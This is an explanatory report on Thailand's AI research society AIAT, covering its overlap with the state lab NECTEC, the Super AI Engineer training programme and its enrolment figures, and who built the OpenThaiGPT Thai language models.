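# The Artificial Intelligence Association of Thailand (AIAT) and its ties to NECTEC

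## What AIAT is, and the people it shares with NECTEC

The Artificial Intelligence Association of Thailand (AIAT) is a scholarly society for people who study and build artificial intelligence, most of them university academics. It dates from October 2015 and organises research conferences and contests. Since 2020 it has also run Super AI Engineer, a free national training programme. Its president, Thepchai Supnithi, has also directed AI research at the National Electronics and Computer Technology Center (NECTEC), a state laboratory central to Thailand's AI policy. Because he has held senior posts at both, an outsider can fairly ask how they divide their work and whether AIAT is independent of NECTEC. Much of the answer goes back to a fairly small group of researchers in Thai language processing.

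### NECTEC and the national plan

NECTEC is Thailand's public research centre for electronics and computing. It is part of the National Science and Technology Development Agency (NSTDA), which belongs to the Ministry of Higher Education, Science, Research and Innovation (MHESI). NECTEC's management plans have to fit the policies and criteria of the NSTDA Governing Board, according to the centre's *Annual Report 2022* (2023). MHESI also relies on NSTDA. The agency's president, Sukit Limpijumnong, represented the ministry at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 (NSTDA, 2025). NECTEC is much older than AIAT. It was nearing its fortieth anniversary in February 2026, according to The Nation's *Thailand must shift from ‘technology user’ to ‘co-creator’ to survive, says NECTEC* (2026), so it had been operating for almost thirty years when AIAT began.

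The NECTEC unit that overlaps with AIAT is the Artificial Intelligence Research Group. Its web page, *Artificial Intelligence Research Group (AINRG)*, lists its fields as image processing, language and semantics, speech and text understanding, and neural signals, and includes passing the results on to Thai users in its job. One of the group's products is AI for Thai, a platform that lets outside developers add ready-made Thai language, vision and chatbot services to their own software. The OECD's policy database entry, *AI for Thai* (2026), credits the group with developing it. *AI Thailand*, by NECTEC's executive director, Wutiwiwatchai (2022), gives the centre's own count of 5,458 developers and 28.1 million requests from 2019 to 2021. The most popular service was word segmentation, with 9.2 million requests. Thai is written without spaces between words, so a program usually has to work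 out where each word ends before it can do much else with a text.

NECTEC also works on AI policy. MHESI and the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society put forward Thailand's National AI Action Plan for 2022 to 2027 in *แผนปฏิบัติการด้านปัญญาประดิษฐ์แห่งชาติเพื่อการพัฒนาประเทศไทย* (2022), and Hasuk (2022) announced the Cabinet's approval on NECTEC's website at the end of July 2022. Wutiwiwatchai's slides summarize the plan's five strategies as ethical, legal and social issues; infrastructure; human resources; technology; and use. The plan aims to create an "effective ecosystem" by 2027 for developing and applying AI in ten sectors, ranging from health and agriculture to tourism and trade, to benefit the economy and quality of life. NECTEC is secretary to the National AI Committee. According to its annual report, it took part in the committee's strategic planning and then drove the implementation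 of the plans. This work continued in June 2026, when NECTEC received policymakers and regulators from across the Asia-Pacific region for a course on AI governance, a visit that NSTDA (2026) linked to the plan.

### A field that began with the Thai language

Thai AI research grew largely out of the effort to make computers handle Thai, and NECTEC was involved early, doing its own research and supporting other laboratories. Thanaruk Theeramunkong, a Thammasat University professor who was then AIAT's president, reviewed this history in a talk on education and the future workforce, *พัฒนารากฐานการศึกษา สู่การพัฒนากำลังคนตอบโจทย์อนาคต* (Theeramunkong, 2018). The talk's account of the early decades relies on a 2014 *AI Magazine* article by Asanee Kawtrakul and Prasong Praneetpolgrang.

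Thailand had its first AI course in 1975. The first national-scale research project, on machine translation, ran from 1988 to 1991 and joined NECTEC with a Japanese centre for international cooperation in computing and five Thai universities and institutes, including Chulalongkorn and Kasetsart. Around the same time, the pioneers of the field were producing the basic tools: a Thai text editor, a thesaurus, electronic dictionaries, and programs that analyse the structure of words. Kasetsart University opened the country's first laboratory for natural language processing in 1994, and NECTEC later supported it as a centre of excellence. NECTEC also had a laboratory for linguistics and knowledge science.

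Given this history, some overlap between AIAT and NECTEC is unremarkable. Thailand's AI researchers in 2015 included NECTEC's staff and many academics who had worked with the centre, so a society formed that year to bring the researchers together would have drawn on both groups. Most of the field was in universities. Theeramunkong's tally for 2018 lists 24 major universities and two national research centres, with 50 laboratories, 200 faculty members and 600 junior researchers in all.

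### October 2015

Theeramunkong gave that talk in Bangkok on 25 September 2018, at NECTEC's annual conference, and used part of it to introduce AIAT. He said the association was founded in the Narita building at Muang Thong Thani, a large development just north of Bangkok, on Wednesday 29 October 2015. But 29 October 2015 was a Thursday, so either the weekday or the day of the month is wrong, and it would take the association's registration papers to settle which. The month is more certain, because AIAT marked its tenth anniversary with an exhibition on 22 and 23 October 2025, which Brickinfo covered in *AIAT's Super AI Engineer Program Celebrates Five Years* (2025).

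The talk lists six aims for AIAT. It was to advance the study of AI in Thailand and the rest of Asia, spread knowledge among its members and anyone else interested, and hold national and international conferences where academics and students could meet people from industry. It was also to publish a scholarly journal for international circulation, represent Thai AI in dealings with academic bodies abroad, and give technical advice to public agencies and private firms. These are ordinary aims for a learned society. None of them mentions NECTEC, and the state appears only as a recipient of advice. They also don't include training engineers by the thousand, which AIAT took up five years later.

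Theeramunkong put the membership at 250, a round number that comes from the association itself. Far more people, 11,683, followed AIAT on Facebook at the time. Still, 250 is respectable next to the 800 or so researchers mentioned in the same talk, even if some of the members were students or people from industry.

AIAT is separate from the similarly named Artificial Intelligence Entrepreneur Association of Thailand (AIEAT), an association for businesses. Both signed an agreement on workforce training with the Asian Institute of Technology on 16 June 2026. According to the press release, Thailand4's *AIT and Six Leading Professional Bodies Join Forces* (2026), Supnithi signed as president of AIAT and Chanwit Boonchuay as president of AIEAT.

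### Conferences came first

AIAT's earliest activities were academic meetings, and NECTEC's researchers took part from the start. Theeramunkong's list of the association's conferences opens with two from 2016. The Pacific Rim International Conference on Artificial Intelligence (PRICAI) met in Phuket that August. The eleventh Symposium on Natural Language Processing (SNLP) was held in Ayutthaya from 10 to 12 February, less than four months after AIAT's founding. An international symposium takes longer than that to arrange, so some of the organisers must have started work before the association existed. AIAT's link to PRICAI probably came through Theeramunkong, who sat on the conference's steering committee, according to a 2019 speaker's biography in ICDAMT's *Keynote Speaker Biographies*.

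In his curriculum vitae, *ประวัติการทำงาน*, Supnithi (2018) of NECTEC listed two books from the 2016 conferences that he had edited with Theeramunkong. One was the selected papers of the Ayutthaya symposium, and the other was the volume of PRICAI workshop papers. They also edited a collection on knowledge and systems sciences in 2017 and another on intelligent informatics and language processing dated 2019, so they had shared editorial work since AIAT's first months. Theeramunkong, who came from a university, was president of AIAT in 2018, and Supnithi later followed him in that post.

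The same document suggests that NECTEC's language researchers used these meetings heavily. Supnithi, a team leader at NECTEC, co-authored three papers at the Ayutthaya symposium, one at a PRICAI workshop and six at the August 2017 symposium. Two of the ten concerned LEXiTRON, an electronic dictionary. Others dealt with translation between Thai and English, an electronic version of the Royal Institute's Thai dictionary, and a collection of language data about Thai food.

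The symposium AIAT organises began in 1993, 22 years before the association. It took its present name, the International Joint Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Natural Language Processing (iSAI-NLP), in 2017, when it met at Hua Hin and included a practical workshop on deep learning. The numbering continued under the new name. The Ayutthaya meeting was the eleventh, and the one in Phuket in November 2025 was the twentieth, as the title of IEEE's *The 20th International Joint Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Natural Language Processing* (2025) shows. NECTEC was a co-host in 2018. For 2025, IEEE's notice lists AIAT as the organiser and Prince of Songkla University's College of Computing as the host. AIAT therefore has a steady role in the series, while the host can be a university as easily as NECTEC. Co-hosting a meeting is normal for a large research centre and gives NECTEC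 no authority over AIAT.

### Who has held which post

Theeramunkong took all three of his degrees at the Tokyo Institute of Technology and became a professor at the Sirindhorn International Institute of Technology (SIIT), part of Thammasat University. He was AIAT's president in September 2018 and still held the post on 21 October 2019, when he gave the lecture *AI is all around* (2019) at Mahidol University. The ICDAMT biography lists him as director of a graduate programme in embedded systems at TAIST Tokyo Tech, a scheme it places under NECTEC's parent agency, NSTDA. It lists no post for him at NECTEC itself.

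In those years AIAT looks at least as close to Thammasat as to NECTEC. MHESI's 2020 funding for Super AI Engineer went to AIAT and Thammasat's SIIT, according to Walailak University's *Congratulations to Mr. Rattanat Ratanaphan, 3rd year student Who have been selected* (2020).

Supnithi is the clearest case of overlap. He took his doctorate at Osaka University and works on machine translation, the use of AI in teaching, and ontologies, which are formal maps of the concepts in a subject. In October 2018 he led NECTEC's language and semantic technology team. He also coordinated a dual-degree programme between NECTEC, the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology and SIIT, Theeramunkong's institute. By August 2024 he directed NECTEC's whole AI research group, the title given in Terrapinn's *Asso Prof Dr Thepchai Supnithi* (2024), a conference speaker's page. ICBIR's *Committee*, the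 committee list of a 2025 business research conference, lists him as an honorary chair, as president of AIAT, and as a general co-chair affiliated with both NECTEC and AIAT.

The presidency thus passed from Theeramunkong to Supnithi after October 2019 and no later than 2025. *Prof. Dr. Thanaruk Theeramunkong*, an undated director's biography from the Thai bank TISCO, still lists AIAT's presidency among his current positions. It is almost certainly out of date, since Supnithi appeared publicly as president at the anniversary exhibition in October 2025, at a signing with King Mongkut's Institute of Technology Ladkrabang (KMITL) on 30 January 2026, and at the Asian Institute of Technology in June 2026.

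It is not quite certain that he still holds both posts. His presidency is confirmed to 16 June 2026, but the latest firm date for his directorship is August 2024, from Terrapinn. The 2025 conference list places him at NECTEC without giving his rank, and the research group's page, which lists him as its contact, is undated. He very probably held both posts in 2025, and nothing suggests that he has since left NECTEC.

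Sanparith Marukatat is a weaker case. He was a NECTEC researcher in 2018, when Theeramunkong credited him and two university colleagues, Kitsuchart Pasupa of KMITL and Thavida Maneewarn of King Mongkut's University of Technology Thonburi, with a set of data on AI in Thailand. The three also wrote a chapter of AIAT's white paper on AI ethics. Marukatat therefore contributed to AIAT's work, but this does not show that he was one of its officers.

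The other officers named in recent coverage have no evident tie to NECTEC. In October 2025 the first vice president was Nongnuch Ketui, an assistant professor who also headed that year's season of Super AI Engineer. Sirikorn Pratum was AIAT's director in January 2026, when she witnessed the agreement with KMITL. *School of Information Technology Ladkrabang Strengthens Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2026), the university's report of the signing, adds that KMITL lecturers have joined the association, helped to organise its conferences and served as committee members and advisers in Super AI Engineer. The president, vice president and director are only part of AIAT's committee, and it is unclear how many of the other seats NECTEC staff hold.

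### Is there formal control?

The people and events that AIAT and NECTEC share are well documented, but they don't show that NECTEC controls AIAT. Control would normally be set out in writing, for example as a right for NECTEC to appoint or approve AIAT's president, committee seats reserved for NECTEC staff, or a say over the association's budget. No such provision appears in the six aims that Theeramunkong set out, in NECTEC's description of its research group, or in the published accounts of AIAT's agreements. If one exists, it would probably be in AIAT's full statutes.

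The agreements suggest that AIAT is independent of NECTEC. At KMITL, Supnithi signed as president of AIAT, and the association's director was the witness. In June 2026, AIAT and five other professional organisations, including bodies for engineers, consulting engineers and building inspectors, signed with the Asian Institute of Technology. NECTEC signed neither agreement, although AIAT's signatory had worked there for years.

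Influence is harder to rule out because it requires no formal agreement. While Theeramunkong was president of AIAT, his main post was at a university and his tie to the state was through a teaching programme. Supnithi has led the association while working at NECTEC, where his work overlaps with much of AIAT's. If he wants the two bodies to pursue the same goals, he hardly needs a rule requiring them to.

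## Super AI Engineer: training a national AI workforce

Of AIAT's activities, Super AI Engineer is the closest to NECTEC's work. At the start of each yearly season, thousands of people sign up for online courses. Tests and contests then narrow them to a much smaller group, who train intensively for about two months and go on to work in a company or laboratory. AIAT's trainees count towards a national target for AI workers that NECTEC has to help meet.

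### The first season

According to AIAT's outline, the 2020 programme was designed to run for twelve months from June. Any Thai national aged 15 or over could apply, and AIAT did not limit the number of applicants. It asked that applicants know at least one programming language, have a basic knowledge of computing and have some experience of working with AI systems.

People applied through one of six regional centres. Universities ran five of them: Chiang Mai in the north, Khon Kaen in the northeast, Burapha in the east, Mahidol in the west and Prince of Songkla's Phuket campus in the south. AIAT and Thammasat's SIIT shared the central one. Theeramunkong headed that centre jointly with Sanparith Marukatat, who had been a NECTEC researcher in 2018, so people with ties to NECTEC were involved in the programme from the start. Each centre had its own quota, which kept applicants from around Bangkok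 from taking all the places.

AIAT planned to select at least 360 people for six weeks of online weekend classes, leading to a certificate in basic AI. At least 100 would then train intensively for two months, five or six days a week, partly online and partly in person. Trainees specialised in one of five fields: robotics, images, signals, large data sets or language. A two-month placement with a company or research centre followed. At least 80 would reach the final, where they would present their work and compete for one million baht in prize money. AIAT also offered a monthly living allowance, except to people whose employers had nominated them.

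The season drew 2,059 applicants and ended with 8 gold, 19 silver and 45 bronze medals, according to AppliedHE's *Thammasat wins Super AI Engineer award*. The medals depended mainly on evaluations by the companies that hosted the trainees. This is a better test than a classroom exam, although the hosts were also partners in the programme. AIAT's collaborators that year included NECTEC, several universities and more than 60 private organisations.

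### Weekly hackathons and new tracks

Later seasons still moved from online study to intensive training and then placement, but they relied much more on hackathons, contests to build a working solution within a short, fixed time. Phuree Phenhirun, a Thammasat engineering student who won a gold medal and 50,000 baht in Season 4, described the routine in AppliedHE's *Thammasat Engineer Tops Super AI Season 4*.

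At Level 1, applicants studied on their own and attended online lectures. In the month or two before selection, they also completed a 36-hour hackathon every week, took theory tests, had an interview and made a video about AI for YouTube. About 200 advanced to Level 2, which ran for a month on site and a month online, with lectures from 9 a.m. to 8 p.m. Each week, companies and other organisations supplied a real problem, which the trainees worked on alone or in one of six teams. The level ended with a theory exam and five or six individual hackathons within 24 hours. Level 3 was a placement of at least two months, after which each trainee presented a project to a committee.

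Until Season 5, the programme trained people to build AI models. In February 2025 AIAT made that training the Engineer track and added two more, according to Bangkok Post's *Super AI Engineer Season 5*. The Researcher track is for people producing new knowledge for international publication. The Innovator track is for people who make applications with existing AI software, and it requires much less technical depth. At Mahidol University, the western centre, the track concentrated on prompt engineering, which means writing good instructions for an AI model. In the east, Burapha University's *Super AI X Development* lists 11 prototypes from the track, including a system that counts sacks of ice and a chatbot for parents of autistic children. AIAT also brought in two networks of regional universities, Rajamangala and Rajabhat, to help train the innovators.

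A "graduate" of Season 5 may have spent months training models or may have learned to use existing ones well. Both are useful, but the headline totals from 2025 onwards aren't quite comparable with earlier ones.

### How many get through

Far more people register than can finish. The figures for the first four seasons come from Supnithi's April 2025 NECTEC slides, *Transforming Workforce Development Through AI in Education*. The Season 5 registration figure comes from Brickinfo's *Thailand’s Super AI Engineer Program Launches Season 6*.

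| Season | Registered | Reached the top level | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,059 | 107 | 5.2% |
| 2 | 5,618 | 126 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 15,041 | 134 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 10,304 | 170 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 12,865 | 687 or 1,224 | 5.3% or 9.5% |

Registrations total 45,887, consistent with the organisers' "over 45,800". The number of people who reached the most advanced level in Season 5 is uncertain because two reports of the same announcement differ. In Brickinfo's report, 1,224 seems to be the total for all five seasons, or 2.7% of registrations. Subtracting the 537 from earlier seasons would leave 687 for Season 5. The Nation's *Thailand Debuts Super AI Engineer Season 6 for AI Economy* (2026) attributes all 1,224 to Season 5, which would bring the total to 1,761, or 3.8%. On either reading, under 4% of registrations led to the top level, and Season 5 produced more top-level trainees than the first four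 seasons combined. The new Innovator track probably accounts for most of the increase.

The share is low mainly because capacity was limited. Season 3 had nearly three times as many registrations as Season 2, but only eight more people reached the top. Intensive training needs teachers, rooms and host companies, which AIAT could not expand as easily as an online course.

At its exhibition in October 2025, AIAT reported 12,718 registrations for Season 5, according to Brickinfo. Of these, 4,576 were for the Innovator track, 3,675 for the Engineer track and 1,003 for the Researcher track. The other 3,464 people were in no track and had presumably signed up only for the basic courses. In total, 1,304 innovators, 368 engineers and 28 researchers advanced. AIAT was far more selective with researchers, at about 3%, than with innovators, at more than a quarter. Supnithi appears to have planned for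 similar numbers in April, with 1,100 innovators, 385 engineers and 15 researchers.

The later figure of 12,865 is probably higher than 12,718 because people were still registering. Level 2 applicants had to apply by 2 March 2025, but the basic courses stayed open to newcomers until 31 October, about a week after the exhibition. The 10,442 registrations reported in the April slides also fit a count that rose throughout the year.

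### Public money and national targets

PMU-B, a public unit that funds research and the training of skilled people, has backed Super AI Engineer since its first year. The season announcements don't give the amounts of this funding. By 2025 PMU-B was describing the programme as part of an initiative called "AI for All". Companies also help. For Season 5, LG contributed laptops worth 2.4 million baht, and Huawei supplied cloud computing.

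NECTEC's role is less clear. One Season 2 medallist worked with NECTEC to build a system that finds a particular person's face in a video, according to AppliedHE's *SIIT Thammasat received medals for outstanding talent*. By Season 5 the centre's role seemed larger. The launch announcement in the Bangkok Post describes AIAT, NECTEC and Rajamangala University of Technology Thanyaburi as the three organisations driving the programme. A deputy executive director of NECTEC spoke at the launch, and Marukatat headed the Engineer track. But the announcement doesn't specify what NECTEC contributed in staff or money. AIAT seems to have handled the day-to-day work, since its vice president headed the season, applications went through its website and its director dealt with sponsors.

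Supnithi divided the work in much the same way in his slides for NSTDA (2024). AIAT leads Super AI Engineer, an intensive nine-month camp, while NECTEC leads workshops on the basic use of its own AI for Thai tools. CMKL University leads a third scheme, for new university curricula. This is a sensible division, with NECTEC teaching beginners and AIAT taking people further.

In the National AI Action Plan, MHESI and the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society set a goal of adding at least 30,000 AI personnel in six years. The Bangkok Post reported in 2024 that NECTEC would receive 1 billion baht to develop 30,000 people with AI skills by 2027, and that the number would rise to 50,000 within five years. The same article also describes the billion baht as the combined investment of public and private organisations, so it may not all be NECTEC's. It does not link the money to Super AI Engineer.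 AIAT was then training about 200 engineers a year, or 600 in three years. NECTEC could not have reached 30,000 at that rate, so most of the target had to come from shorter and easier training.

Supnithi's slides of April 2025 support this. They split the national target of 30,000 into 1,000 AI professionals, who do research or build core technology, 9,000 engineers, who develop tools and applications, and 20,000 beginners, who use existing tools. Two-thirds of the target is therefore for people who can use AI, a much lower bar than "AI personnel" might suggest. Supnithi counts 1,178 engineers from Super AI Engineer, or 13% of the 9,000, and 4,049 beginners, or 20% of the 20,000. The engineers are the 537 who reached the top level in the first four seasons plus 641 at a lower grade.

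Supnithi's count includes 126 engineers from the first season, which began before the plan did. Without them, the share falls from 13% to just under 12%. The count also shows how closely the interests of AIAT and NECTEC align. Supnithi, the president of AIAT, was presenting as a member of NECTEC, and he counted AIAT's trainees towards a target that NECTEC had a budget to meet.

### What happens after training

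The main evidence on jobs comes from the organisers. According to Supnithi, by April 2025 the first four seasons had put more than 150 AI engineers into industry and led to more than ten start-ups. The employers listed on his slides include several large banks, the conglomerate SCG, the state electricity authorities and NECTEC. If the 150 all came from the 537 people at the top level, they make up at least 28% of that group. The true figure could well be higher, since many of the trainees were students who may have gone on to further degrees. But the slides don't show how many of the 150 already had a job when they applied, or would have found one anyway.

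The demand for placements is somewhat better evidence, because it depends on what employers did. Supnithi's slides list 61 organisations that offered 131 jobs for trainees and wanted 335 people to fill them. No season had yet produced more than 170 people at the top level, so companies were asking for more trainees than AIAT could send. This suggests that they found the trainees useful, or at least inexpensive, but it doesn't show how many were hired afterwards.

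At least one trainee's placement led to published research. Pawarit Ruangjutiphophan, who won first place in Season 3, spent the placement at KBTG, the technology arm of Kasikornbank, working on a method that helps a small language model answer questions in Thai by giving it access to a structured store of facts. AppliedHE's *Thammasat students develop AI for ‘ThaiKALA’, a Thai language question answering tool* recounts how the work became a published paper. Supnithi also lists leading international conferences, including NeurIPS and ACL, among the opportunities open to trainees, along with scholarships in Thailand and abroad, but the slides don't give the number of papers.

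Burapha University says the first four seasons produced over 500 highly competent AI professionals, which is consistent with Supnithi's figure of 537. It also says graduates have earned more, but gives no amounts. AIAT reported that Season 5's innovators had produced more than 210 projects and that three to five start-up teams were in preparation among its engineers. Contest prototypes need much more work before they become products people pay for, and it's too early to know how many of these projects and teams will last.

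No independent evaluation of Super AI Engineer seems to exist, though one would not be especially hard to do. AIAT turns away many capable applicants each year for lack of places, so a researcher could compare those who just got in with those who just missed out, looking at how many in each group were working in AI two years later and what they earned. Without such a comparison, it is impossible to separate the effect of the training from the talent and determination of people who can complete a 36-hour hackathon every week.

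Registrations can't fill that gap because they don't show how many people opened or finished a course, and someone who signed up in three different seasons may appear in the total three times. They do show that many Thais are interested in AI and that AIAT can reach them well beyond Bangkok. This interest isn't limited to AIAT's program. The AI FOR ALL Hackathon, a separate contest in 2026, drew 8,302 applicants, 72% of them with beginner or basic skills, according to RYT9 (2026).

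Estimates of the national shortage don't help either. The Ministry of Digital Economy and Society put it at over 80,000 people when Season 5 began, and the same figure was still in use in November 2026. Even if the figure is right, a programme that trains about a thousand people a year would barely reduce the shortage. At the Season 5 launch, an MHESI official said that more than half of the people trained in AI in Thailand don't work in IT-related fields. Some of them may be using AI in a hospital or a factory, which is a goal of the national plan, but this is still a reason not to assume that a certificate leads to a job in the field.

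### Season 6 and other training in 2026

AIAT closed Season 5 and opened Season 6 at MHESI's premises in March 2026, again with PMU-B's support. The new season is open to people of any age with no background in AI, and it puts more emphasis on skills such as problem-solving and fitting AI into a business. AIAT also wants trainees to collect credits in a "credit bank" so that they can build a record of their skills over several years. If employers and universities come to accept those credits, completing the lower levels would be worth more than a certificate of attendance.

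The association has begun to use the same method outside the state programme. *微軟攜手泰國 AI 協會 強化當地 AI 工程人才發展* (方, 2026) describes a training scheme that AIAT ran with Microsoft from February to May 2026. As in the state programme, the number of participants fell at each stage, with 444 people completing the online courses, 93 going on to an advanced bootcamp and 53 reaching the final hackathon. The winning team turned photographs of buildings into 3D models to help sell repossessed property. Microsoft promised all 53 finalists career advice, though again there are no figures yet on who found work. The scheme is small, but it shows that AIAT can find a training partner other than NECTEC or PMU-B.

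AIAT's June 2026 agreement with the Asian Institute of Technology (AIT) is aimed at people who already have a profession. AIT and the six professional bodies that signed it want to prepare Thai engineers for AI and raise professional standards, according to the Thai announcement on ThaiPR.NET (2026). AIT will lead its part through a new school, whose main course is a master's degree for working professionals. Students study partly online and finish with a project in their own workplace, Thailand4 reports. The ThaiPR.NET announcement doesn't specify whether AIAT will teach, help set standards or only lend its name, and it gives no budget or number of people to train.

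## OpenThaiGPT: who built the Thai language model

OpenThaiGPT is a series of free-to-download Thai chat models that four organisations, including AIAT and NECTEC, launched together in April 2023. It has no obvious owner, unlike Super AI Engineer, which is plainly AIAT's programme despite the help it gets from others. By 2026, the people releasing new versions of OpenThaiGPT credited a company, iApp Technology, and AIEAT, the association for AI businesses, but not AIAT or NECTEC.

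### The launch

Leesa-nguansuk (2023) reported in *Nectec, agencies roll out Open ThaiGPT* that NECTEC presented the project at a seminar on 24 April 2023. Its partners were AIAT, AIEAT and the NSTDA Supercomputer Center (ThaiSC). They wanted a free chat assistant that other developers could adapt and that could answer questions in Thai, translate text and suggest computer code. They promised version 1.0 by June 2023 but finished it in April 2024.

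The main reason for building OpenThaiGPT was dependence on foreign technology. Supnithi said at the seminar that Thailand should make generative AI, not only use it. In early 2024, NECTEC's Wutiwiwatchai told the Bangkok Post that foreign companies could raise their fees if Thailand had no credible alternative. Language was another reason. In support of a later model, NSTDA argued that systems trained mainly on Western data struggle with Thai dialects and cultural context.

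ThaiSC's contribution was LANTA, which Supnithi called the largest supercomputer facility in Southeast Asia. Pantip.com, a popular Thai web forum outside the four-way partnership, provided text. NECTEC had researchers who could discuss the model in detail. According to Leesa-nguansuk's *Creating a Thai language AI tool* (2023), Prachya Bookwan outlined its abilities and planned size, and Apivadee Piyatumrong explained what would make it trustworthy. AIEAT's president, Kobkrit Viriyayudhakorn, talked about business uses. Neither of Leesa-nguansuk's articles specifies what AIAT would supply. Supnithi spoke for both AIAT and NECTEC, where he directed the AI research group.

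The work had begun before the launch. OpenThaiGPT's software history dates the first package to 28 February 2023, eight weeks before the seminar. The first trial model was trained on 298,678 question-and-answer pairs from 70,000 Pantip discussions and a set of Wikipedia questions by iApp. Viriyayudhakorn, who also runs iApp, published the early models under a personal account. AIAT may have helped informally in those weeks, but the larger institutions seem to have joined a small project already under way.

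### AIEAT's part

It is unclear when AIEAT began, but it was active by May 2023, when Viriyayudhakorn cited its study of the Thai AI industry. The study attributed most of the industry's revenue to 105 AI companies, 50 system integrators and 50 makers of automation hardware, the kinds of firms AIEAT exists to serve.

The people running the two associations come from the same academic circle. SkillLane's *Dr. Kobkrit Viriyayudhakorn*, a biography for an online course, lists two degrees from SIIT, Theeramunkong's institute, including a master's in embedded systems under the TAIST Tokyo Tech scheme, in which Theeramunkong also worked. It lists no post at AIAT. Chanwit Boonchuay had taken over as AIEAT's president by June 2026. No known officer of either association appears to have held office in the other, although full committee lists might include someone who has.

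The associations also jointly organised a two-day AI forum in Bangkok in August 2023, where finalists from Super AI Engineer's third season presented their work, according to Business Events Thailand. They have different interests, though. In the Bangkok Post article *Thailand urged to upgrade status to AI application creator*, Supnithi spoke for AIAT about training people, while Viriyayudhakorn spoke for AIEAT about corporate demand and economic growth. OpenThaiGPT's official website and contact address use AIEAT's domain, which suggests that the project has been based at AIEAT.

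### How to make a Thai model

Training a large language model from scratch takes enormous amounts of text and computing power, so OpenThaiGPT's developers built each version on a base model that a foreign company had already released. They used Google's ByT5 for the launch version, then Meta's Llama and Llama 2, and later Alibaba's Qwen.

The usual next step is to train the base model further on Thai text. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a passage, and the training program adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. OpenThaiGPT (2024) reports using more than 65 billion Thai words for version 1.0.0. The developers also added over 10,000 common Thai words to the model's vocabulary, the fixed list of chunks it uses to read and write. A model has to spell out any word missing from this list in many small pieces. By the developers'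 measure, OpenThaiGPT wrote Thai ten times as fast with the longer list.

A model at this stage is good at continuing text but often bad at answering questions. Developers fix this with instruction tuning, which trains the model on pairs of requests and suitable answers. Version 1.0.0 used over a million pairs.

OpenThaiGPT's model of August 2023, with 7 billion parameters, did no better than random guessing on two tests, scoring 25% on a reading test with four choices per question and 45% on a reasoning test with two. By April 2024 the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 55.9% across nine sets of Thai tests, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at 43.1% and behind GPT-4 at 60.7%. The developers ran those tests themselves, but an outside group, Float16.cloud, found the same order on the Thai questions in M3Exam, a collection of school exam questions. The 70-billion model scored 48.3%,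 against 34.1% for GPT-3.5 and 56.0% for GPT-4. The 7-billion model scored only 25.1%, so most people who wanted to run OpenThaiGPT on a modest computer still had a weak model.

### Version 1.5 as an example

In November 2024 the developers switched to Qwen 2.5. *OpenThaiGPT 1.5* (Yuenyong, Viriyayudhakorn et al., 2024) explains that they skipped further training on Thai text and went straight to instruction tuning because Qwen already supported Thai and their computing power was limited.

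The OpenThaiGPT team used more than 2 million Thai training pairs. Some came from over 30 proprietary collections, and others from a set of 11,992 conversations. The team also generated new examples with Llama 3.1, a large Meta model, then used a second copy to judge their quality and kept only the good ones. They mixed in about 20% English data to preserve the model's English ability.

To reduce computation, the team used LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. This let them train on a single server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, which the company Siam AI provided. Finally, they trained the model on about 5,000 examples to discourage rude answers and make it refuse socially sensitive topics.

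The team's own benchmark has 1,169 multiple-choice questions from university entrance tests, national school exams, the licensing exam for investment consultants and Thai versions of three international language tests. Comparing OpenThaiGPT's score with that of the Qwen model of the same size isolates what the Thai tuning added.

| Parameters | Qwen 2.5, correct answers | OpenThaiGPT 1.5, correct answers | Gain |
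|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 753 | 769 | 16 |
| 14 billion | 830 | 836 | 6 |
| 72 billion | 877 | 897 | 20 |

These are small gains. The largest model improved from 75.0% to 76.7%, and half of its 20 extra correct answers came from one of the language tests. It gained more on two other benchmarks, averaging 67.1% against Qwen's 63.4%. That put it just above GPT-4o, at 66.3%, and just below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 68.4%. Better models have since replaced both, but this was a strong result for a freely available Thai model in 2024.

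Most of version 1.5's ability in Thai, as measured by these exams, came from Alibaba. The Thai work could still be worthwhile, since exam questions are a poor measure of whether a chatbot writes natural Thai or avoids offending people. But the Thai partners were sharing credit for a fairly small addition to a Chinese model, and the project had reduced Thailand's dependence on foreign technology less than its launch suggested. It did give Thais a copy they could run on their own machines, whatever a foreign supplier later charged.

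### Who gets the credit

The people named on each release are better evidence of who did the work than the speeches at the launch.

| Release | Named authors or makers | AIAT named in the text? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1.0-beta, May 2023 | Three authors, with addresses at iApp, Mahidol University and the conglomerate SCG | Yes |
| 1.0.0-beta, 2023 | Sixteen authors | Yes |
| 1.0.0, April 2024 | The same sixteen authors | No |
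| 1.5, November 2024 | Four authors, from Mahidol, iApp, AIEAT, the Big Data Institute and Kasetsart University | No |
| 1.6 and R1, April 2025 | Three authors, from Mahidol, iApp, AIEAT and a research centre for informatics | No |
| OpenThai 2.0, August 2026 | iApp, with AIEAT | No |

AIAT's strongest credits date from 2023. *OpenThaiGPT 0.1.0-beta* (Viriyayudhakorn, Yuenyong and Ruksujarit) and *OpenThaiGPT 1.0.0-beta* (Viriyayudhakorn, Yuenyong and colleagues) both describe the model as "powered by" volunteers, AIEAT and AIAT. Both list Pantip and ThaiSC as sponsors, and neither mentions NECTEC. OpenThaiGPT's software credits name AIEAT and AIAT as collaborators but put NECTEC in a longer list of supporters, alongside Microsoft and Nvidia. The developers ranked AIAT's involvement above NECTEC's, even though NECTEC had led the announcement.

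"Powered by" could mean staff, money or just the use of a name. None of the sixteen authors gave an address at AIAT or NECTEC, but thirteen gave personal addresses, so some may have belonged to either organization. Graduates of Super AI Engineer would have been obvious recruits for a volunteer project.

AIAT's trainees worked with the model in 2024. During a Season 4 hackathon, one team adapted OpenThaiGPT 1.0.1 to answer questions about tables of data, for example by turning a request for the number of male customers into a database query. AIAT's *Super AI Engineer Development Program Season 4* (2024) records that the team published the result under AIAT's name and thanked OpenThaiGPT, AIAT, NECTEC and ThaiSC for organising the contest. This is good evidence that AIAT and NECTEC were still cooperating with the project a year after its launch, but weaker evidence that AIAT helped to build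 OpenThaiGPT, because the trainees started from a finished model and nothing indicates that their changes went into later versions.

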